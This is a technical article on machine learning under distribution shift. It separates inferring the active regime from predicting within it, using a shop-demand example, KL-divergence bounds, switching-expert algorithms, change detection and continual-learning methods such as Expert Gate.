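# Learning under distribution shift: identifying the active regime versus predicting within it

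## Regimes, distribution shift and the two problems

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor learned from and the data it later has to work on. Standard machine learning theory assumes that past and future cases come from one fixed source, but in reality the source can change. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) cite a sepsis-warning system in use at hundreds of American hospitals, which performed much worse in practice than its vendor had claimed.

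Many distribution shifts occur because the world moves between a limited number of conditions, such as a shop's ordinary and promotion weeks or an economy's expansions and recessions. A regime is one such condition, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes, or the mix of inputs, stays fixed. Prediction from data that come from several regimes involves two problems. Identification is inferring from the available data which regime is active, either as a single answer or as a set of probabilities. Within-regime prediction is predicting the outcome given the regime.

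### Kinds of shift

In this section, x is the predictor's inputs, or covariates, y is the outcome it predicts, and p(x, y) is the joint probability of the two. This joint probability factors as either p(x) p(y | x) or p(y) p(x | y), where the bar means "given". The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Because few of its training pictures were dark, the model has little data to support its predictions at night.

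Label shift is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer. Fewer people have it, but those who do have the same symptoms as before. Such a shift can still make predictions wrong. Suppose that a fifth of a clinic's patients have the infection, and that fever occurs in 80% of them and in 10% of everyone else. Two thirds of the feverish patients then have the infection. If prevention brings the infected share down to 5%, that figure falls to about 30%, and a doctor who still diagnoses the infection in every feverish patient will be wrong about most of them.

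Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates it with soft drinks, whose names vary by region in the United States, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region.

Real shifts seldom fit a single type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone covers common tasks, and analyses a kind of shift in which one follows the other. Terminology also varies. That paper gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, whereas *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* reports a usage in which the term means a change in class frequencies or in the probability of a class given the inputs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which presents a method for tracing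 a change in performance to particular shifts, stresses that many shifts don't affect a given model's performance and that some even improve it.

### The regime as a hidden variable

The root cause of a drop in performance may also lie in something outside the model's inputs, as *Why did the Model Fail?* points out. The regime is often exactly that. Call it z, and let "history" stand for all the inputs and outcomes up to now. Then

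p(y | x, history) = Σ_z p(z | x, history) × p(y | x, z)

The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all regimes, of the probability that the regime is active times the probability of the outcome if it is. The first factor is identification and the second is within-regime prediction. This follows from ordinary probability theory and one assumption, that the history gives no further information about the outcome once the regime and today's input are known. The assumption fails if customers who stocked up yesterday stay away today. The list of regimes must also be complete.

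A hidden regime explains much of concept shift. Cai and colleagues list changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors as one cause of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. One repair they suggest is to find an extra input that makes the relation stable again. Such an input plays the role of z. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also allows for a hidden regime, because it treats the outcome as random even when the input is given, whereas existing theories had assumed one fixed outcome for each input.

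### A shop with two regimes

Suppose a shop forecasts its daily demand, which is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units in the ordinary regime and 140 in the promotion regime. The standard deviation is 20 in both. The regimes are equally common, and each continues to the next day with probability 0.95, so it lasts 20 days on average. The supplier runs the promotions, and the manager has to infer them from her sales.

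Suppose she starts with no idea which regime is active and sells 140 units today. Sales of 140 are about 7.4 times as likely in a promotion as on an ordinary day, so the probability of a promotion rises from 50% to 88%. The chance of a switch overnight lowers it to 84% for tomorrow. The formula then gives an average forecast of 0.84 × 140 + 0.16 × 100, or about 134 units.

If she forecasts 100 units for a promotion day, she will run short by 40 on average. Two different mistakes could lead to this same forecast and shortfall. She may know that demand averages 140 on promotion days but have mistaken this day for an ordinary one. Or she may know that a promotion is on but have the wrong figure for it, perhaps because the only promotion in her records fell in a week of heavy snow.

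The two errors need different fixes. If she mistook the day, she needs a better way to tell the regimes apart, such as calling the supplier. More sales figures from past promotions would not help, because her promotion average is already right. If instead that average is wrong, she needs those sales figures, and calling the supplier would not help because she already knows what the supplier would tell her.

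Cai and colleagues make a similar point with a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was right 70% of the time there, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland simply has more of the people whose employment was hard to predict in West Virginia, reweighting the old data may be enough. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the model may need new labelled data from Maryland or additional inputs. If Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in the West Virginia data, a survey of those groups would help. This analysis separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, rather than identification from within-regime prediction, but the practical lesson is still to diagnose the cause of the errors before choosing a remedy.

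### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the manager gave a promotion an 80% probability and there was one, her log loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If the day was ordinary, it is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, and the loss is infinite if she gave the actual outcome zero probability. For a quantity such as demand, log loss uses the height of the forecast curve at the actual figure instead of a probability.

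Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. It is zero when the two are the same. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals the squared distance between their averages divided by twice the variance, which for the shop's two regimes is 40² / (2 × 20²) = 2. So when the manager forecasts with the ordinary curve on a promotion day, her log loss is on average 2 units higher than it would have been with the right curve. The extra loss is 2 whether she mistook the regime or had the wrong average for it, so the score alone is not enough to divide a loss between identifying the regime and predicting within it.

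### What makes the problem easy or hard

A regime may be new or one that has occurred before. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, mention the four seasons, the rooms in which a robot works and the neighbours of a country as conditions that are few and can recur. A predictor can keep what it learned under such conditions and reuse it when they return. A new regime is harder to handle because the formula has no term for it. The shop has no demand curve for the month after its only competitor burns down, and identification can at most show that none of the listed regimes fits.

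The speed of a change also affects how easy it is to detect. Widmer and Kubat expected abrupt switches to be easier to handle than slow ones, and tested this by replacing one rule with another either at once or over 50, 100 or 200 examples, during which some cases still followed the old rule. The more sudden the change, the easier it was to detect. A slow change looks like noise at first, as when a measuring device starts to fail only now and then. But if each step is small, a predictor can keep up by updating on recent data, without identifying the regime. Dive into Deep Learning recommends this for cases such as traffic cameras whose lenses wear down over the years. Widmer and Kubat report, however, that theorists of drift start from the observation that no learner can track a rule that flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example.

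A regime may be visible in the inputs, as night is when the picture is dark, or only in the outcomes, which arrive after the forecast has been made. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme case in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same, so the pictures cannot reveal the change. Most practical cases lie somewhere in between. Widmer and Kubat describe a program that distributed work among computers and had to determine which machines were overloaded. The right rule depended on the kind of work in progress, but the program had access only to the lengths of the queues.

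Identifying today's regime is also a different task from predicting tomorrow's. If the manager learns for certain that a promotion is on today, the chance of one is still only 95% tomorrow and 74% a week from today. Studying today more closely cannot raise either number, but checking the supplier's calendar could.

### Early history

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated economic growth much as the manager has to treat her sales. The parameters of his model depend on an unobserved state that switches at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state (a Markov process). Hamilton inferred the switches from growth figures using a filter, an algorithm that updates the states' probabilities as data arrive and also makes it possible to estimate the parameters. In American data from after the Second World War, the economy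 switched between positive and negative growth. Hamilton proposed these switches as an objective criterion for dating recessions, and estimated that a typical recession permanently lowers national product by 3%.

Two years later, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) gave neural networks a similar structure. When one network learns different subtasks on different occasions, the subtasks interfere with each other, and the network learns slowly and generalizes badly. To reduce this interference, the paper used several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that assigns each expert a probability based on the input. The training error was essentially the log loss of the mixture, so the gate corresponds to the first factor in the formula and the experts to the second. Unlike the manager, the gate uses only the current input and no history.

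The system divided up its task without being told how. On recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, different experts took on different pairs of easily confused vowels. The system reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network of similar size (1,124 against 2,209 for the smaller versions). It was no more accurate, though, since every system in the comparison classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In a follow-up on another vowel task, Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the kind of division depends strongly on the gating network's input.

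Widmer and Kubat used the term "hidden context" for the unseen condition that determines which rule applies. Their example is mild weather, which means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Their FLORA programs learn from a window of recent examples and shrink it by a fifth when signs such as falling accuracy point to a change. One version, FLORA3, also stores old rules and searches them when such signs appear. In a test that cycled through three rules, FLORA3 did worse than its predecessor when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes reinstated an old rule by mistake. Once the first rule had returned, FLORA3 recovered faster in almost every period. It never ended up with exactly three stored rules; mostly it had between four and seven.

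Later researchers have often worked on one of the two problems at a time. In *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) mostly assume that the boundaries between periods are known and focus on adapting a predictor to a new period from a moderate amount of data, such as the first few days of a month. Their applications include sales prediction.

There are four main views on how to combine identifying the active regime with predicting within it. The first is that a predictor should identify the active regime and then use only what it has learned about that regime. The second is that each regime should have its own predictor, with the forecasts averaged according to the regimes' probabilities. The third is that one network should be trained on data from many regimes and infer the active one from the recent examples in its input, without a separate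 identification step. The fourth is that identification is often not worth the effort, and that a single predictor that performs reasonably well in every regime will work better.

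## How the total loss divides between identification and prediction

Log loss combines errors about the regime with errors in predictions within it. A forecaster who later learns the true probabilities can calculate the most that each kind of error could have added to her loss. She does this with the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the extra loss from forecasting two things together into a part for each.

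### The general bound

Let p denote true probabilities and q the predictor's estimates. p(z) is the true probability of regime z given today's input and everything seen so far, and q(z) is the predictor's estimate of it. p(y | z) is the true distribution of the outcome y in regime z, and q(y | z) is the predictor's estimate of it. All four are conditional on today's input, which is left out of the notation to make the formulas easier to read.

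Suppose that the predictor had to forecast the regime and the outcome as a pair. The probability of a pair is p(z) × p(y | z), and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the average extra log loss is a sum as well:

KL(p(z, y) ‖ q(z, y)) = KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)) + Σ_z p(z) × KL(p(y | z) ‖ q(y | z))

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the extra loss from predicting with q when p is true. The right-hand side consists of an identification term and a within-regime term. The within-regime term averages the errors of the regimes' forecasts, weighted by how likely each regime is.

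In practice the predictor only has to forecast the outcome. But the chain rule also works in the other order. The extra loss on the pair equals the extra loss on the outcome plus the average error about the regime that remains after the outcome has arrived. This remaining error can't be negative, so

KL(p(y) ‖ q(y)) ≤ KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)) + Σ_z p(z) × KL(p(y | z) ‖ q(y | z))

*On w-mixtures* (2017) proves the same bound for any two mixtures with equal numbers of components. If the mixtures have the same components, the within-regime term is zero and only the divergence between the weights remains. The bound is older than that paper. According to *Consistency of Variational Bayes Inference for Estimation and Model Selection in Mixtures* (2018), it first appeared for mixtures of normal distributions, and later work confirmed that the proof holds for mixtures in general.

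The bound can be loose, as the shop example shows. After a day with sales of 140, the correct probability of a promotion tomorrow is 84%. Suppose the manager ignores the sales and stays at 50%, but has the right demand curve for each regime. Her identification term is then 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.5) + 0.16 × ln(0.16/0.5), or 0.253, but her actual extra loss on tomorrow's demand is only 0.136. The other 0.117 is the error about the regime that will remain, on average, after she sees tomorrow's sales. This error adds nothing to tomorrow's loss, but it can make later forecasts worse if she carries it forward.

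If a promotion raised average demand by only 10 units instead of 40, the same misjudgement would still give an identification term of 0.253, but the extra loss would fall to about 0.014. If promotions had no effect on demand, the extra loss would be zero however large the misjudgement, because both regimes would give the same prediction. Identification and prediction errors can also offset each other. A manager who underestimates how often promotions happen but overestimates how much they raise demand may still make a reasonable forecast, but the bound adds the two errors together.

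We can also compare the manager with someone who knows the regime for certain, instead of with the best forecast anyone could make from the same information. For that person, p(z) is 1 for the active regime, and the identification term becomes −ln q(z), the log loss on the regime itself. With the correct probability of 84% that the promotion continues, the manager loses at most 0.17 more than that person if it does and at most 1.83 more if it doesn't, which averages to at most 0.44. She needs more information to remove this extra loss, because she already reasons correctly from the information she has.

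### When the two losses add exactly

The bound becomes an equality when the outcome determines the regime, because no error about the regime can remain once the outcome is known. This happens in class-incremental learning, where a system learns groups of classes one after another, say cats and dogs first and cars and trucks later, and must then classify a picture without being told its group. Each group, or "task", corresponds to a regime. Since no class belongs to two groups, anyone who knows that the picture shows a cat also knows the group.

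Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, start from this fact. In general the probability of a class is a sum over all tasks, but here every task except one contributes zero, which leaves a single product:

P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x)

The probability a classifier gives to a class is the probability it gives to the task, called task-id prediction (TP), multiplied by the probability it gives to the class within that task, called within-task prediction (WP). If a classifier gives the animal group a probability of 0.8, and "cat" a probability of 0.75 within that group, its probability for "cat" is 0.6. If the picture does show a cat, the log losses are 0.22 for the group and 0.29 for the class within it, and their sum, 0.51, is exactly the loss on the full answer.

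Write H_TP(x), H_WP(x) and H_CIL(x) for the log losses on the task, on the class given the task, and on the class without that help. Theorem 1 is then

if H_TP(x) ≤ δ and H_WP(x) ≤ ε, then H_CIL(x) ≤ ε + δ.

The total loss is low when identification and prediction both do well. The theorem holds whether one trains the two parts together or separately, and improving either part while the other stays fixed lowers the upper bound on the total loss.

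Theorem 4 goes in the opposite direction and shows that if H_CIL(x) ≤ η, some within-task predictor and some task predictor each have a loss of at most η. A product of probabilities is never larger than either factor, so neither part's loss can exceed the total loss. Any finished classifier contains both predictors, even if it has no separate identification step. Adding up its class probabilities within each task gives the task predictor, and dividing each class's probability by its task's total gives the within-task predictor. The theorem is therefore very general but a rather weak guide to design, since it applies equally to every way of building the classifier.

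Theorem 2 connects task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Give each task k its own detector, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to that task, and write H_OOD,k(x) for the detector's log loss. The theorem has two halves:

- If H_TP(x) ≤ δ, then using the task probabilities as detectors gives H_OOD,k(x) ≤ δ for every task k.
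- If H_OOD,k(x) ≤ δ_k for every k, then rescaling the detectors' outputs to add up to 1 gives a task predictor with H_TP(x) ≤ e^(δ_c) × Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k)), where c is the correct task.

Good task prediction therefore yields good detectors, and the converse also holds, but the limit on loss for the converse contains a sum over tasks that can grow quickly. Suppose there are ten tasks and each detector gives the right answer a probability of 95%. The correct task then gets 0.95 and each of the nine wrong ones gets 0.05. After rescaling, the correct task has a probability of only 0.95/1.40, or 68%. The log loss of this task prediction is 0.39, compared with 0.05 for each detector and the theorem's limit of 0.53. A detector that seems good on its own may therefore not be good enough when there are many regimes.

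Kim and colleagues conclude that doing well at both identification and prediction is necessary and sufficient for doing well at class-incremental learning. The theorems apply to a model that has finished training, and they concede that the theory "gives no guidance on how to do it". This is a large omission because a system that learns its tasks in sequence may never see a cat and a car during the same stage of training. It therefore gets little training in distinguishing them, and learning about cars may damage its ability to recognize cats. The theorems also concern log loss, whereas the experiments, which combine existing continual learners with better detectors, measure accuracy.

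The exact split depends on the classes being disjoint. If "dog" appears in both the first and second batches of data, Kim and colleagues can keep the classes disjoint by assigning it to the first task and treating the later pictures as more examples for that task. The shop manager can't separate her regimes this way because sales of 120 are equally likely in either one, so her two losses add up to more than her total loss.

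### The price of identification over time

A single day's bound doesn't show how the loss from not knowing the regime accumulates. Suppose the regime never changes but is unknown, and there are K predictors, one for each possible regime. A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each predictor a weight of 1/K, and it forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each outcome, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

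The probability that this mixture gives to the entire series of outcomes is the average of the probabilities the K predictors give to it. The average of K nonnegative numbers is at least 1/K times the largest. Taking logarithms, Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best single predictor by at most ln K. For eight predictors this is 2.08 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), or exactly 3 bits (the unit with base-2 logarithms). The limit applies to the total over all days, so the excess loss per day becomes negligible in a long series. It also holds for every series of outcomes, including one that an opponent chose to make the mixture perform badly.

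This mixture is a poor choice if regimes change. In the shop, an ordinary day provides an average of 2 nats of evidence against a promotion. After 20 ordinary days the promotion's weight has fallen to about e^(−40), and bringing it back to even odds would take about 20 promotion days, which is longer than the average promotion lasts.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, address this with an algorithm called Fixed Share. After each update, it takes a small fraction α of every predictor's weight and redistributes it equally among all of them. A predictor that has done badly for years therefore keeps a little weight and can recover quickly when its regime returns. In the shop, where the probability of a switch is 5%, the probability assigned to a promotion the next day never falls below 5%, and a day and a half of typical promotion sales is enough to raise it to 50%.

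The yardstick for this algorithm is also more demanding. Instead of the best single predictor, it is the best way to cut the series into segments and assign a predictor to each. With K predictors, T steps and m segments, Koolen and de Rooij give the limit on the extra loss as

m ln K + (T − 1) × [−a ln α − (1 − a) ln(1 − α)]

where a is the actual frequency of switches, (m − 1)/(T − 1), and α is the frequency that the algorithm assumes. The part with ln K pays for finding out which predictor to use in each segment, and the rest pays for finding out when the segments begin.

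Suppose there are 8 predictors, 1,000 steps and 4 switches. The first segment can use any of the 8 predictors, and each of the four later segments can use any of the 7 that the previous segment didn't use, so specifying the predictors takes 14.2 bits. The four switches can fall in about 41 billion different sets of places, so specifying their timing takes another 35.3 bits. The total is about 50 bits, or 0.05 bits per step, and more than two thirds of it is for timing. Fixed Share has a guarantee close to this, 52.6 bits, if α matches the actual frequency of switches. Doubling the number of predictors would add only about 5 bits to the count, whereas a fifth switch would add about 10.

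If the assumed switching rate α is wrong, the extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the series. In this example, if an algorithm expected a switch every 20 steps but switches occurred about every 250, its guaranteed limit on the extra loss would be 106 bits, twice the limit with the correct rate. Koolen and de Rooij therefore also describe methods that learn the switching rate from the data or decrease it over time.

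Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm predicts almost as well as someone who knew the best segments, without finding those segments or producing a list of switches. The limits on its loss compare it only with what the K fixed predictors can achieve. If all eight are bad, the algorithm will do almost exactly as badly as the best way of combining them, because the 50 bits cover only the loss from identification.

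When the predictors themselves have to learn, within-regime errors again add to the total loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses a setting in which the two sources of loss are easy to separate. The data are binary sequences in which the probability of a one changes at times not given to the predictor. The paper measures extra loss relative to an oracle that is given both the switch times and the probabilities. It also includes a predictor that is given only the switch times and restarts its count of zeros and ones at each one. This predictor's extra loss comes from having to learn each new probability. Any further loss by a similar predictor that isn't given the switch times comes from not knowing when the switches occur.

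### Why hard-to-tell regimes can be cheap

Under log loss, regimes that are hard to tell apart are often not the most dangerous, because the same number measures both how fast evidence accumulates to distinguish them and how much loss is added by predicting with the wrong one.

On a promotion day, the average evidence for a promotion is the average of ln p(y | promotion) − ln p(y | ordinary), which is the KL divergence between the two demand curves. Using the ordinary curve to predict on a promotion day increases the average loss by the same amount. With the shop's standard deviation of 20, that amount is gap²/800.

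The manager needs ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence to go from even odds to 99% confidence (odds of 99 to 1). The table shows roughly how long this takes if the regime doesn't change in the meantime, and what she would lose if she used the wrong curve throughout.

| Gap in average demand | Evidence per day, and loss per day from the wrong curve | Days to 99% confidence | Total loss over those days |
|---|---|---|---|
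| 40 units | 2 nats | 2.3 | 4.6 nats |
| 20 units | 0.5 nats | 9.2 | 4.6 nats |
| 10 units | 0.125 nats | 37 | 4.6 nats |

With a gap of 10 she needs sixteen times as long to recognise the promotion, but each day of error adds a sixteenth as much loss. The total loss is the same in every row. If she weighed both curves from the start instead of using the wrong one, her total extra loss in a lasting regime would be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the gap.

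The average promotion lasts only 20 days, so with a gap of 10 she will seldom reach 99% confidence, but this adds little to her loss. Using the wrong curve for an entire 20-day promotion would add 2.5 nats of loss on average, compared with 40 nats for a gap of 40. She could also ignore the regime and forecast 105 every day, which would add about 0.03 nats a day.

The shop manager's loss from identification is also limited when the gap between regimes is large. Because she knows how often the regimes switch, she loses no more, on average, than the number of nats needed to specify the whole sequence of regimes. For a switching probability of 5%, this is about 0.2 nats a day, plus 0.69 nats for the starting regime. The limit holds even for a promotion that multiplies demand by ten, since a single day's sales would show whether it was running.

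This balance between detectability and harm holds for log loss but not necessarily for other measures of loss. Suppose the stockroom floods on 1 day in 1,000 in one regime and 1 day in 100 in another. In the wetter regime, each day provides about 0.014 nats of evidence on average, so reaching 99% confidence would take nearly a year. Wrongly assuming the drier regime adds only the same 0.014 nats a day to the log loss, but a manager who bought too little insurance because of that assumption could lose the shop.

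The balance also depends on the evidence coming from the outcomes. If the inputs reveal the regime, identification may be easy even when the regimes call for the same predictions. Identification can also be hard when the regimes call for very different predictions. If cats and dogs swap names, the old classifier gets everything wrong, and it can stay wrong indefinitely unless new labels arrive.

### When the mix of regimes changes

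A predictor's loss can rise simply because difficult regimes become more common, even if it identifies regimes and predicts within them as well as before. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analyses this third source of loss in a world that switches between a calm regime and a crisis.

Let R₀ and R₁ be a predictor's error rates in calm and crisis, and let π be the share of crisis data in training. If the present regime is calm and the probability of a crisis at the next step is p₀₁, then

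R_future − R_mix = (p₀₁ − π) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R_mix is the error rate on the training mix and R_future is the expected error rate at the next step. The same identity holds for a longer period if the actual share of crisis days replaces p₀₁. Suppose a predictor is wrong 10% of the time in calm and 30% in a crisis. If crises made up 20% of the training data and make up 50% of the days after deployment, its error rate rises from 14% to 20%. The increase is the 30-point change in the mix times the 20-point difference in error rates. It disappears if the mix stays the same or if the predictor does equally well in both regimes.

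The one-step version also covers cases in which the world has not changed. In the shop, half of all days are promotion days, but after an ordinary day the probability of a promotion is only 5%. Tomorrow's mix therefore differs from the long-run mix every day, although the shop's rules stay the same. A predictor that relies on the long-run mix misses this difference, which a predictor that tracks the regime already takes into account.

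A lasting change in the mix can also make identification worse if the predictor keeps using the old frequencies. If the supplier begins to run promotions on 80% of days and the manager still starts from 50%, her identification term on a day with no other evidence is 0.19 nats. The general bound covers this ordinary identification error. The rise from 14% to 20%, by contrast, happens without any new mistake.

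Poudel also gives an upper limit on how much the mix can matter. The difference between R₁ and R₀ is at most the sum of two quantities. The first measures how well classifiers of the chosen kind can distinguish calm inputs from crisis inputs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The second is the smallest combined error that a single classifier of that kind can achieve across the two regimes. If the inputs look alike and one rule fits both regimes, a change in the mix does not increase the loss. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped between regimes, the inputs still look alike, but any classifier that is right in one regime is wrong in the other, so the combined error is always 1 and the limit does not constrain the difference.

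If the training data contain no crises, part of the loss is unavoidable. Poudel proves this with two imaginary worlds that are identical in calm periods but assign opposite labels to inputs that occur only in crises. A learner cannot tell from calm data which world is real, so it must guess, and in at least one world it will be wrong at least half the time on those inputs. More calm data doesn't help. Once the data include crises, the worst-case loss shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, the number of roughly independent blocks of data. Slow switching makes this number small. By Poudel's formula, 1,000 days of the shop's records count as 12 blocks of 77 days.

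Poudel then tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. A statistical model labelled each day as calm or crisis. Five kinds of predictor learned from eight years of data to forecast whether the index would rise or fall the next day, and were tested on the following two years. There were 84 such windows. For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the change in the share of crisis days by how well a classifier could tell the two regimes apart. When the calculation used the test period's actual crisis share, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the change in error caused by the shift in mix. When it used only the training data, with the estimated p₀₁ in place of the future share, the correlation was 0.084, which is not clearly different from zero. Yet the regimes were very easy to tell apart, scoring 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poudel concludes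 that crises are obvious in hindsight but their arrival can't be predicted from the training data.

The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Poudel calculated the change in error from the same change in crisis share that goes into the penalty, so a good part of the 0.729 comes from that shared input. The high score for telling regimes apart is also unsurprising, because the regime labels came from returns and volatility, and the predictors used past returns and volatility as features.

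The training-only version may also have failed for a simpler reason. It uses the probability that a crisis begins the next day to forecast the share of crisis days over two years. These are different quantities, which in the shop would be 5% and about 50%. The long-run share would be a more sensible forecast, but in Poudel's model it is also the expected share in the training data, so it would predict no change in the mix. Forecasting a change requires information beyond past frequencies, such as the supplier's calendar.

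## The case for identifying the regime first

The most direct way to handle several regimes is to keep a separate predictor for each, identify the active regime, and use only its predictor. The shop manager would keep one demand curve for ordinary days and another for promotions, and decide each morning which to use. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA3, with its stored rules, was an early program of this kind.

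The main argument for this approach is that a predictor doesn't have to relearn a regime that returns. If the manager has kept her figures from the last promotion, she can use them as soon as she recognises the next one. If she keeps only one forecast and adjusts it to recent sales, she has to raise it gradually from 100 to 140 whenever a promotion starts, and lower it again when the promotion ends.

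Separate predictors also protect what a system has learned. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages performance on old data. In *Expert Gate*, Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016) trained one image classifier on indoor scenes, then on bird species and then on flowers. Its accuracy on scenes fell from 63.4% to 50.3% after it was trained on the birds, and to 46.0% after the flowers. Their system, which trained a separate network for each dataset, classified 63.5% of the scenes correctly at the end.

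Errors are also easier to trace and repair when the two parts are separate. If the manager's forecasts are bad during promotions, she can check whether she recognised the promotions and whether her forecasts were good when she did. She can correct her promotion average without changing how she recognises a promotion. The two kinds of error may still be measurable in a single network, but retraining it to reduce one can increase the other.

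### Detecting a change from outcomes

The manager has to infer promotions from her sales, so she needs an identification method that works from outcomes. A standard one is the cumulative-sum detector, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. The evidence from one day is ln p(y | promotion) − ln p(y | ordinary), where y is that day's demand. For the shop's two demand curves this simplifies to (y − 120)/10. Sales of 120 are equally likely in both regimes and add nothing, sales of 140 add 2, and sales of 100 subtract 2. The total after day t is

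S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (y_t − 120)/10)

and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4.6 and a promotion begins on Wednesday.

| Day | Sales | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 104 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 97 | −2.3 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 131 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| Thursday | 152 | +3.2 | 4.3 |
| Friday | 138 | +1.8 | 6.1 (alarm) |

From Saturday, the manager uses her promotion curve and runs the detector in reverse, adding (120 − y)/10 each day, to find out when the promotion ends.

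The total is not allowed to fall below zero, because evidence from a long ordinary period would then delay the alarm, as it does for a Bayesian mixture that assumes a fixed regime.

A promotion day adds 2 to the total on average, so reaching 4.6 takes about 2.3 days. The real delay is closer to 3 days, because the detector updates only once a day and the total usually overshoots the threshold. In a long ordinary period, the average time between false alarms is at least e^4.6, or about 100 days, and for the shop it is nearer to 500. Doubling the threshold to 9.2 would add only 2.3 days to the delay but raise the guaranteed average to about 10,000 days. The detector is less useful when the regimes are similar. If promotions raised demand by only 10 units, most of them would end before the alarm.

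The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, points out that the probabilities of the regimes do not by themselves tell an investor when to act, because rebalancing a portfolio costs money. For a single change, Engelund looks for the rule that minimises

b × (probability of a false alarm) + c × (expected delay)

where b and c are the costs of a false alarm and of a day's delay. If the regime is fixed but unknown, the cost of naming the wrong one takes the place of the cost of a false alarm.

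In the simplest problems, the best rule is to act when the probability of a change passes a fixed threshold. In Engelund's model of share prices, where the change raises long-run volatility, the best threshold depends on current volatility, and it falls or stays the same as current volatility rises. In simulations where the investor could not observe volatility directly, a rule that optimised the timing of the decision had a lower estimated loss than a simpler rule that used the same estimated probabilities.

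### Recognising a regime from its inputs

If inputs differ between regimes, a system can identify the regime before any outcome arrives. Most methods for this come from class-incremental learning, where the regimes are tasks and the pictures or texts tend to differ from one task to the next. They usually work on features, the numbers a pre-trained network computes from an input, rather than on raw pixels or words.

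The simplest method stores a prototype for each regime, which is the average of some of its training examples, and chooses the regime whose prototype is closest to the new input. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) does this for language models with only ten examples per task. It computes features with a network that never changes, so old prototypes remain valid as the system learns new tasks. *Hierarchical Prompts for Rehearsal-free Continual Learning* (2024) instead computes a new input's features once for each task, using that task's settings, and chooses the task whose stored features are closest. The computation needed therefore grows with the number of tasks.

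A prototype contains no information about how much a regime's inputs vary. Suppose a system classifies a camera's pictures as day or night by their brightness. Night pictures have an average brightness of 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and day pictures an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 20. A picture with a brightness of 30 is closer to the night average, but it is four standard deviations from that average and only one and a half from the day average. If brightness is normally distributed in both regimes, a brightness of 30 is about 240 times as likely in the day as at night. A system that fits a probability density to each regime takes this difference in variation into account.

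Fitting a density is hard when each input consists of thousands of numbers. Aljundi and colleagues instead use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compresses features into 100 numbers, too few to copy every input exactly, so it learns to reconstruct only the kind of input it trained on. Expert Gate trains one autoencoder per task, runs each new picture through all of them, and uses the predictor for the task with the lowest reconstruction error. All the autoencoders have to scale their inputs the same way so that their errors are comparable.

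Aljundi and colleagues state that the error estimates the negative log-likelihood of the input, which would make this a way of comparing densities. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) later describes the error more cautiously, as an energy function that is low for inputs similar to the training data and high for others. Energies don't have to correspond to probabilities that add up to 1, so comparing them between autoencoders is less justified.

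With scenes, birds and flowers, Expert Gate chose the right network for 99.2% of test pictures. With cars, aircraft and human actions added, it chose correctly 97.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on pictures from all six tasks at once. Running all six networks and using the most confident one gave an average accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 67.3% for Expert Gate. A network can be very confident about a picture unlike anything it trained on, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether its regime is active. These regimes were fairly easy to tell apart, though, since flowers look little like aircraft.

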